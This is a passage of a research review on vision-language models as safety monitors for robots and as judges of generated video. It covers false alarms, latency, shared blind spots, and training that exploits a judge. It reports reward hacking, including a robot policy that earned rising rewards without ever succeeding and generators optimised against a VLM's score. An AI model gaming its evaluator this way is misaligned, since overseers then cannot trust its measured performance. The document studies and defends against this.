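where v is its speed and a is how hard it brakes. At 1 m/s, with braking of 0.5 m/s² and half a second each for reaction and margin, that is 3 seconds. The most generous version of the test accepted warnings up to 5 seconds earlier than necessary, so between 3 and 8 seconds ahead in this example. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events.

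| Monitor | In time | Too early | Too late | No warning | Frames labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 | 66.1% |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 | 54.3% |
| Qwen, 6 images and sensor readings | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 | 70.3% |

InternVL with six images gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events (97.7%), but it also often warned when nothing was wrong. It mislabelled 45.7% of all frames, and only 28.4% of frames were not safe. Even if it mislabelled all of those, it must have raised a false warning on at least 24% of the safe frames. A monitor that warned all the time would have covered all 86 events. The share of unsafe events that got a warning in time, at most 22%, is a better measure of what these models can do.

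Confidence was only sometimes a useful sign of error. With images alone, Qwen's confidence had a correlation of 0.29 to 0.35 with being right, so an operator could give its low-confidence answers less weight. Part of this correlation may come from confident "safe" answers on a dataset where most frames are safe. InternVL gave the most warnings in time, but with 26 or more images its correlation was about −0.5, so it was more confident when it was wrong.

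The researchers conclude that general-purpose VLMs can support early safety monitoring. Their figures only weakly support using these three models that way and are little evidence about larger current ones. The TIAGo labels come from a laser scanner, so a few lines of code applying the same limits to the same readings would label every frame correctly. The test also leaves out the hazards for which a VLM would be most useful, such as those that depend on telling a knife from a spoon, which a VLM might be able to do but a laser can't.

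### Ten thousand episodes

Guardian's published rates can only illustrate what an operator would experience, because they describe failed steps rather than danger. Suppose a monitor catches 76% of unsafe episodes and wrongly flags 9% of safe ones, and 100 of 10,000 episodes are unsafe.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Safe episodes | 891 | 9,009 | 9,900 |

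Of the 967 alarms, 76 are correct, a precision of 7.9%. The operator gets almost twelve false alarms for each correct one, and 24 dangerous episodes trigger no alarm. At the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.8% for most alarms to be correct.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 891 | 7.9% |
| 3% | 297 | 20% |
| 1% | 99 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 88% |

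Even the first table understates the false alarms if the monitor checks each episode several times. With five independent checks, each with a 9% chance of a false alarm, a safe episode has a 1 − 0.91⁵, or 38%, chance of at least one. That would be about 3,700 false alarms.

Whether a precision of 7.9% is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it pauses the arm for ten seconds, the 891 false alarms add about two and a half hours of pauses over 10,000 episodes, which is acceptable if the 76 correct alarms prevent injuries. If every alarm takes a person away from other work for five minutes, the false ones take up 74 hours, and people will soon start to ignore the alarms.

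### Speed, view and force

A correct verdict can still come too late. While a monitor works for t seconds, an arm moving at speed v keeps going, and then it has to brake:

stopping distance = v t + v²/(2a)

An arm moving at 0.5 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² travels 2.2 metres before it stops if the verdict takes 4.3 seconds, and 40 centimetres if it takes 0.68 seconds. The knife in the earlier example was 20 centimetres from the hand, so the verdict would have to arrive within 0.28 seconds to prevent contact. Guardian was designed to check finished steps, for which a delay of a few seconds is fine. With these delays, a VLM could help decide whether a robot should start moving a knife near someone, but a faster system has to stop the robot once it is moving.

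More cameras usually help. Averaged over all of Guardian's test sets, accuracy on steps rose from 72% with one view to 83% with several when the model received each image separately. Pasting the views into one grid, as some earlier detectors did, lowered accuracy to 74%. I-FailSense gained about three points from a second camera on real footage but lost two in simulation. Extra cameras also cannot show a finger that the gripper covers on every side.

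Forces don't appear in the picture. A gripper that holds a glass gently looks almost the same as one that is about to crush it, and a hot pan can look like a cold one. The cup in the third clip may have started to slip before any pixel changed noticeably. Force, touch and temperature sensors measure these things directly, and a VLM that receives only images can't replace them.

### Looking for danger inside a world model

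Testing whether a robot will knock a knife towards someone is dangerous on real hardware. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) ran such tests in generated video instead, as described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings so that it could take the current image and a series of planned arm positions and generate what four cameras would record next. The robot's control policy then acted on those generated images.

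They first checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, it ranked eight versions of a policy accurately by success rate but predicted lower rates than the robots achieved. To measure ranking errors, the team found the largest real gap in success rate between each policy and any policy the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these gaps. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time in real trials, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. It has swapped the last two, whose real rates are 10 points apart, so the gaps are 0, 0.10 and 0.10, and the average is about 0.07. This measure doesn't reflect that every prediction is far too low. An accurate ranking is enough to choose the best policy, but a safety test also has to estimate how often something dangerous happens.

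The team then used an image editor to change the starting picture, for example by adding a soft toy, a coloured cloth or an unfamiliar object. The simulator correctly predicted that nearby toys would reduce the strongest policy's performance least and that having to handle an unfamiliar object would reduce it most. The videos also showed why unfamiliar objects caused problems. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar object, a banana.

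For the safety tests, the team added hazards to the picture and left the instruction vague, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles would be unsafe to handle. They left out plainly dangerous instructions because a filter could reject those without running the policy. The team found several kinds of unsafe behaviour in the simulator and reproduced examples on a real robot.

Reproducing them proves that those dangers were real, but it can't reveal the ones that the simulator missed. This is where impossible events become a safety problem:

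- A physical error can hide a danger. If the generated knife passes through the hand without a mark, or a glass stays up with most of its base over the table's edge, a harmful action looks harmless.
- An error can also invent one. A second knife may appear beside the hand, or a cup may fall out of a grip that would have held.
- Errors can change what the policy does next. If the hand vanishes from the generated images, the policy has nothing to avoid.

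These errors can cancel out. Suppose 40 of 1,000 runs would be dangerous in reality. If the simulator misses 20 of them and shows danger in 20 safe runs, it still gives the correct rate of 4%, although half of the dangers it shows are false and half of the real ones are missing. Testers can discover a false danger by trying the scene on hardware under controlled conditions, but they have no reason to try a scene that the simulator wrongly showed as safe.

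An overseer of simulated tests therefore has to judge whether the events in each run could have happened and whether they were dangerous. *RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well a VLM makes each judgment. The researchers gave seven video generators a picture of a real robot and an instruction, which could be normal, difficult, impossible to carry out or harmful. The test did not involve a robot policy. Three people scored 1,260 of the videos, and GPT-5.4 scored the same videos from 20 frames each. The table shows the rank correlations between the human and GPT-5.4 scores.

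| Criterion | GPT-5.4 with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| The video avoids the harmful act | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| The robot completes the task | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| The arm and the object interact plausibly | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| The object and its surroundings interact plausibly | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| The robot arm keeps its shape and appearance | 0.13 | 0.48 |

GPT-5.4 agrees with people about safety almost as well as people agree with one another, and much less well about physics. But safety is easier to score than it sounds, because the score applies only to videos with a harmful instruction, about 140 of those that people scored, and GPT-5.4 received the instruction. It only had to recognize whether the robot had done what the text described, which is close to judging task completion, and didn't have to notice a hazard itself. The Gemini team's vague instructions would be a much harder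 test.

Li and colleagues also found that generators can invent objects to fit an instruction. When the text mentioned a white cup that wasn't in the picture, both Cosmos-14B and Kling 2.6 added one and moved it. Kling followed instructions best overall, which made it less safe when the instructions were harmful. People gave it the lowest possible safety score on nine of ten instructions to damage property and five of ten to attack someone.

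In simulated safety tests, a VLM like GPT-5.4 could help find runs in which a robot appears to do something harmful. But it is poor at checking whether the contact in those runs was physically realistic, and reviewing only the runs that look harmful will miss any danger that a physical error has hidden.

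## Whether judges and generators share blind spots

A physical error is most likely to hide a danger if the judge tends to miss the errors that the world model tends to make. There is a simple argument for expecting this:

1. VLMs and video generators learn from similar footage, most of it real.
2. If that footage rarely shows some kind of event, both kinds of model handle the event badly.
3. Judges therefore miss the errors that generators make most often.
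4. So checking generated video with a VLM fails where it is needed most.

Judges and generators probably train on similar footage, though this is hard to check because the leading companies publish little about their training data. It is less certain that similar footage leads to similar errors. A generator learns to remove noise from video and a VLM learns to answer in words, so the same gap in the training data can affect them differently. For example, a judge can catch an error in a video of breaking glass by noticing that two fragments have merged, which is easier than placing every fragment correctly in every frame, as a generator must.

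A judge may also do badly for other reasons. In *SPOTLIGHT*, Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues (2025) had people mark 1,604 errors in 600 generated videos, then asked VLMs to find and explain them. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 12.6% of the errors in both timing and explanation, compared with 26.8% for people. *SPOTLIGHT* notes that generated video is probably unlike anything in a VLM's training data. That would make a judge worse on all generated video, but not especially likely to miss the most common errors. Training data also doesn't explain all of the weakness, since dividing the work between several agents built on the same small Qwen model raised its score from 8.0% to 13.3% without retraining.

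### Weak judges and shared blind spots

A judge shares a blind spot with a generator if its misses fall on that generator's typical errors more often than they would by chance. Suppose a generator makes 100 errors, 80 of them vanishing objects and 20 penetrations. For each of the three judges below, the miss rates on the two kinds of error average 40%.

| | Vanishing objects missed | Penetrations missed | Errors missed out of 100 |
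|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 40% | 40% | 40 |
| Judge with a shared blind spot | 60% | 20% | 52 |
| Judge with the opposite pattern | 20% | 60% | 28 |

In general, if p_k is the share of the generator's errors that are of kind k, and m_k is the share of that kind that the judge misses, then

share of errors missed = Σ p_k m_k = m̄ + K × cov(p, m)

where K is the number of kinds and m̄ is the judge's average miss rate across them. The covariance, cov(p, m), is positive when the judge misses more of the kinds that the generator makes more often. It is zero for the weak judge and adds 12 percentage points for the judge with the shared blind spot.

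A judge's low score is therefore not evidence of shared blind spots, because it may come entirely from m̄. Some errors are also so brief or small that anyone would miss them. If generators make many of these, the covariance will be positive for every judge, including people. Comparing the judge with human viewers helps to rule out this explanation for a positive covariance.

### First-person video and hidden properties

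Physion-Eval, the comparison of VLMs with untrained viewers by Zhang and colleagues, provides some evidence of a shared blind spot. Its trained annotators found errors in more of the first-person videos than the third-person ones. The first-person videos also had more errors each (1.56 compared with 1.28), and slightly more severe ones. People found the errors in first-person videos easier to notice, so those videos weren't simply harder to judge, but the VLMs missed more of the errors in them. This is roughly the pattern that the argument predicts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generators have had little first-person video to learn from and that strong camera motion adds to the difficulty.

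The results for individual generators fit less well.

| Generator | Third-person videos with an error | First-person videos with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| All five | 83.3% | 93.5% |

Hailuo did about equally badly on both categories, and Wan did better on first-person video. Yet no VLM achieved a J above 9.8% on first-person video from any of the five generators, including Wan. The judges' trouble with first-person video therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether the generator also struggled with it. The comparison also covers only two categories, and the first-person clips all come from kitchens, so the kitchen setting could explain the difference as well as the camera's position does.

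The generators and the VLM judge also both did poorly on hidden properties, which the first frame can't show. When the prompts in *PhysicsLENS* stated such a property, only 28 of 119 videos mostly or fully reflected it. Given a prompt about tea as thick as molasses, all four generators produced a believable pour of ordinary tea. Qwen3-VL 32B barely distinguished the videos that reflected the stated property from those that didn't (AUROC 0.57). Both the generators and the VLM did better on general plausibility. People rated 47 of the same 119 videos plausible, and the VLM reached an AUROC of 0.75 when asked about specific errors in videos with ordinary prompts.

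Judges and generators may both learn how things look much better than how heavy, thick or slippery they are. GPT-5.5's weak results on the simulated Physion++ trials are consistent with this. But part of the PhysicsLENS result has simpler explanations. MAGI generated 21 of the 34 plausible videos that ignored the stated property. Its robot often barely moved and completed only 6.7% of these tasks, and a robot that never pours the tea can't show how thick it is. Still, half of the other three generators' plausible videos also ignored the property. A judge has to infer thickness mainly from how fast a liquid flows, which is hard to measure from eight frames.

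### Walking through walls

*Non-penetrating World Models* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best evidence against the argument. It tests six interactive world models, which generate video from a moving camera that a user steers. Its benchmark, NoPeBench, has 100 routes through realistic scenes in the Unreal game engine, and every route leads into a wall or another solid object. Each model receives true footage until shortly before the collision, then generates five more seconds while the command to move forward stays on.

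In the real engine, the camera stops at the wall or slides along it. The researchers reconstructed the camera's path from each generated video and placed it on the engine's map of the scene. They counted a violation if the camera entered a solid object, jumped through it between frames or made it vanish. This measurement doesn't use a VLM and was right on 366 of 391 test videos with known outcomes.

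The table shows the share of routes with a violation, before and after the researchers added a correction called NoPeWorld.

| World model | Without correction | With NoPeWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-Nomas | 95% | 40% |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 89% | 7% |
| HY-WorldPlay | 86% | 15% |
| Echo-WM | 86% | 3% |
| Evoke-Turbo | 77% | 30% |
| WorldPlay2 | 11% | 1% |
| Average | 74% | 16% |

WorldPlay2 did well because it often backed away from the obstacle, against the user's command. The average barely changed when the prompt included an extra sentence that named the obstacle, gave its distance and told the camera to stop or slide.

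Dai and colleagues tested four VLMs as judges on 269 videos that three people had labelled, 44 of which contained a violation. If the judges shared the generators' blind spots, they should have missed most of these violations.

| Judge | Violations caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 71% |

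The world models violated solidity on most routes, and the two strongest judges caught most of the violations. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 40 of the 44, so its true detection rate is probably between 79% and 96%. These judges and generators therefore don't share a serious blind spot for this kind of error.

The test favoured the judges in some ways. A camera that goes through a wall changes the whole picture, whereas a robot's finger that goes through a cup changes a small part of it. The prompt also gave the VLMs the rule for what counts as a violation, and the researchers had refined it on other videos from the benchmark. Even so, the two open models missed more than 40% of the violations, so a developer who can only run open models gets much less protection.

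### Information that the generator doesn't use

The same study also tested whether the world models lacked the relevant information. While a world model generates video, each of its layers computes a large set of numbers, its hidden states. NoPeWorld uses them as follows:

1. The researchers run 729 Unreal videos through the world model, without changing it, and collect its hidden states.
2. At each moment, they take 34 possible movements and use the true map of the scene to calculate whether a disc with a radius of 25 centimetres would hit anything.
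3. They train a small network, with under two million parameters, to predict these results from the hidden states.
4. During generation, software checks the user's command with this network. If the command would lead to a collision, the software substitutes the safe movement closest to it, such as a slide along the wall.

On recorded footage, a network trained on the world model's hidden states caught between 88.5% and 99.4% of the dangerous commands, depending on the world model. One version reads only the hidden states from the previous stretch of video, so it predicts the collision before the world model begins to generate it. That version reduced LingBot-World's violations from 89% to 4%. The same kind of network trained on pixels or compressed video did hardly better than always keeping the user's command. The hidden states therefore already contained most of the information needed to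 locate the obstacle, in a form the network could use.

For Hy-Nomas, the correction also changed at least 31% of the safe commands. But on the 50 routes with nothing in the way, the corrected world models kept going in at least 92% of the videos.

These results weaken the inference that training on similar footage leads to similar errors. Training had given the world models enough information about walls, but their output didn't reflect it. Dai and colleagues suggest that training videos almost never show a commanded movement blocked by an obstacle, so a world model learns to carry out every command. A judge can't fail in this way because it has no movement command to carry out.

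Like world models, VLMs can lose information they have extracted, as they did in the tests by Ballout and colleagues. But because VLMs lose it when producing text and world models lose it when producing images, there is no obvious reason why they should lose the same information.

### Error rates by kind of violation

RP-Bench allows a broader comparison because Yang and colleagues tested VLMs on five kinds of violation. The first column of figures below gives the average violation rate across the five generators, and the others give AUROC.

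| Violation | Videos with a violation | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot deformation | 75.7% | 0.795 | 0.770 | 0.757 |
| Contact | 45.0% | 0.800 | 0.744 | 0.728 |
| Object deformation | 38.0% | 0.843 | 0.735 | 0.764 |
| Persistence | 25.8% | 0.919 | 0.911 | 0.829 |
| Solidity | 22.2% | 0.781 | 0.683 | 0.654 |

If the judges shared the generators' blind spots, they should be worst at detecting the most common violations, so AUROC should rise from the top of the table to the bottom. Gemini 4 Argon's AUROC does rise over the first four rows, but penetrations, in the last row, are the rarest violation and also the hardest for all three VLMs to detect. Over all five rows, the rank correlation between violation rate and AUROC is 0 for Gemini 4 Argon, 0.4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whereas shared blind spots would make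 it negative.

Five kinds of violation are too few to settle the question, as the effect of that one row shows. Even a correlation of −0.9 or lower would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The violation rates also depend on what the videos show. Any robot arm can change shape, but when a robot pushes a block across an empty table, there are few chances for one solid to end up inside another.

Differences between generators are evidence against a shared blind spot, at least for solidity. Gemini 4 Argon was best at detecting penetrations in videos from HunyuanVideo and Wan2.2, which produce the most, and worst in videos from the two Cosmos models, which produce the fewest. Perhaps the penetrations that remain in a better generator's videos are smaller and briefer. If so, judges will miss a growing share of the errors as generators improve, even if judges and generators share no training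 data.

### Models with common parts

Research on language models shows that separately built models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options and evenly spread mistakes, they would match 33% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different developers and designs.

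Shared blind spots matter most for developers who use several VLMs as judges. On NoPeBench, Claude Opus 5.5 missed 9% of the violations and GPT-6 Astra missed 19%. If their misses were independent, only about 1.7% of violations would get past both. If GPT-6 Astra missed everything that Claude missed, 9% would get past both, and adding GPT-6 Astra as a second judge would catch nothing new. The NoPeBench paper doesn't report how many misses the two models share.

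A video generator and its judge usually have less in common than two language models do, but that is changing. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that can both generate video and answer questions about it. A developer could use the same model to generate robot videos and judge them. The larger version scores 57.8 on robotics questions, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 58.2, so it would be a natural choice of judge.

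Cosmos 3 partly separates answering questions about video from generating it. It processes video for questions with an encoder trained to match pictures with language, and compresses video for generation with a different encoder, taken from the generator Wan2.2. The two streams also pass through different sets of parameters, but joint attention connects them in every layer, so the part that generates video can use what the reasoning part has extracted from the prompt and pictures.

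An error in the reasoning part could affect both generation and judging. For example, if that part treats a transparent box as open, the generator might move a cup through the box's wall, and the same model, used as a judge, might make the same mistake and accept the video. This is only a hypothesis, and the separate encoders could prevent the shared error, because the judge would examine the finished video with an encoder that the generator doesn't use. RP-Bench includes videos from the smaller Cosmos 3 model, but Yang and colleagues tested only VLMs from Google and Anthropic on them, so their results don't show whether Cosmos 3 misses its own errors.

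A direct test would compare errors scene by scene. Researchers could have a generator continue 100 scenes and record each scene in which it breaks a law of physics (G). They would then give the judge a violation of the same kind in each scene, made by a simulator so that its size and length are controlled, and record the scenes in which the judge misses it (M). The excess overlap is

P(G and M) − P(G) × P(M)

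If the generator fails in 50 of 100 scenes and the judge in 40, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 20 scenes. An overlap of 32 would exceed that by 12 scenes, or 0.12 of the total, and would be good evidence that the two tend to fail on the same scenes. Repeating the test with people as judges would show whether those scenes are also hard for people.

None of the benchmarks above reports such a comparison. RP-Bench comes closest to having the data for one, because its five generators all attempted the same 130 tasks. Researchers could check whether a judge's misses on one generator's videos occur on tasks that the other four also fail.

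### Blind spots created by selection

A generator can acquire a judge's blind spots even if they share none at first. Suppose 10 of 100 clips contain a vanishing object and another 10 contain a penetration. The judge catches nine of the vanishing objects but only two of the penetrations, and the developer discards every clip it flags. Penetrations made up half of the errors before this filtering, and they make up eight of the nine that remain. Running the same judge again with the same settings would find none of those nine.

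Training that uses a judge's score as the reward repeatedly changes the model to produce whatever scores higher. This includes real improvements, but also errors that the judge rates as improvements.

Narayanan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCo*, show that a VLM's reward can nevertheless improve physics. They first trained a generator on more than 100,000 simulated videos to respond to settings for friction, bounciness, softness and applied force. They also trained a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to answer questions about such videos, and it reached about 85% accuracy. The generator then made new videos, and the VLM answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the object moved in the direction of the force. Training reduced the loss

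L = −Σ log σ(ζ₊ − ζ₋)

where ζ₊ and ζ₋ are the VLM's raw scores for the right and wrong answers to a question, and σ squeezes their difference to between 0 and 1. If the right answer leads by 2, the question adds 0.13 to the loss. If the wrong answer leads by 2, it adds 2.13. The software traces the loss back through the VLM to the video, and from there to the layers of the generator that handle the physical settings.

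This method could easily have produced videos that fool the VLM, because it calculates which changes to the picture would raise the VLM's score. Physics-IQ, which doesn't rely on a VLM, provides a check. On its original scoring, the reward raised the score from 38.9 to 43.6 when the generator made clips of the length it had trained on and the software repeated the last frame to fill the remaining time. For clips generated at full length, the score rose only from 35.3 to 36.3, and the score for scenes involving heat fell from 40.1 to 33.1.

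The VLM's reward therefore brought a real but modest improvement. Narayanan and colleagues report larger gains on simulated scenes, where the average error in force direction fell from 38 to 23 degrees. But a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B measured that error, and the reward came from the same kind of model, so some of the gain could come from videos that this kind of model scores as more accurate than they are.

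### Rising rewards without success

A robot policy can exploit a judge much more completely. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg. Its only reward came from a VLM that watched each attempt and decided whether it had succeeded. The reward rose, but the robot never completed the task in five training runs. The VLM often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut.

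When success is rare, a policy trained on a judge's rewards is likely to learn from the judge's errors. Suppose an untrained policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge rewards 90% of successes and 5% of failures. In 10,000 attempts, the policy gets 9 rewards for succeeding and about 500 for failing, so it mostly learns to repeat the failures that the judge accepts. The judge's precision then gets worse, because those failures become more common.

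Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the judge's instructions before training began. They cut each of a few successful demonstrations into clips that all start at the beginning but stop at different points, so that most of them end before the task is finished. A second VLM then proposed better instructions, based on the clips that the judge had got wrong. The software kept a new version if it raised

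(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

The tiny weight on finished clips reflects the researchers' view that a false reward is much worse than a missed one. But it also means the search could settle on instructions that never give a reward, since these still score 1 out of a possible 1.01. To avoid this, the researchers repeated the search from different starting points, with different VLMs proposing the changes, and kept the best result. Policies trained with the new instructions learned better in several simulated tasks, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot.

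The physics in these experiments was correct because it came from a simulator or the real world, so the policy could exploit only mistakes in judging whether the task was done. Gumbsch and colleagues note that other researchers already train policies inside video world models with a VLM as the judge. There, a policy could also learn movements that trigger useful errors in the world model, such as a grasp that misses the cup but makes it jump into the gripper. The policy would be rewarded only if the judge accepted the jump, so training would reinforce movements that cause errors the judge misses, even if those errors were rare at first.

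### Safeguards

Replacing the VLM with a measurement doesn't remove the problem. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PhysRVG*, rewarded a generator for keeping objects close to the paths they followed in real videos. At first, the generator learned to produce simple straight motion and avoid collisions. The researchers corrected this by giving the frames around a collision more weight:

reward = −(average over objects and frames of w_t × |p_real − p_generated|)

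Here p is the object's position in the picture and w_t is larger near a collision. Objects in the final results were on average 15 pixels from their true positions, compared with 113 for MAGI-1, which also continued from real video. Part of the lead is due to training, which rewarded reducing this same distance. On VideoPhy-2's physics score, which training hadn't used, the lead was 0.44 to 0.38.

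Several judges are harder to exploit than one. In *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs that animate physical events, with rewards based on the finished videos. Three VLMs answered between 4 and 12 questions about each video, and the majority decided. In the main version, a video earned a reward only if it passed every question. A fourth VLM, not used in the training, passed 11.1% of the smaller model's attempts, up from 4.4% before this stage of training.

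Voting helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is still wrong 15% of the time. The training and test judges here were also not fully separate, because one of the three training judges was Qwen3-VL and the test judge was Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model from the same family.

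Wang and colleagues therefore had people check the videos as well. People and the VLM agreed on 88.2% of cases before the reward training and 88.7% after it, and the researchers conclude that there is no clear evidence of exploitation. Overall agreement is a poor test when most attempts fail, though the stable figure is reassuring. If people and the VLM both passed about 11% of attempts, a judge that failed every attempt would also agree with people about 89% of the time. The disputed 11.3% of cases would also be enough to include every attempt that the VLM passed.

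A more useful figure is the share of videos passed by the judge that people also accept, measured before and after training. Exploited errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs, so a developer with a limited budget for human review should spend most of it on those outputs throughout training, not only at the end.
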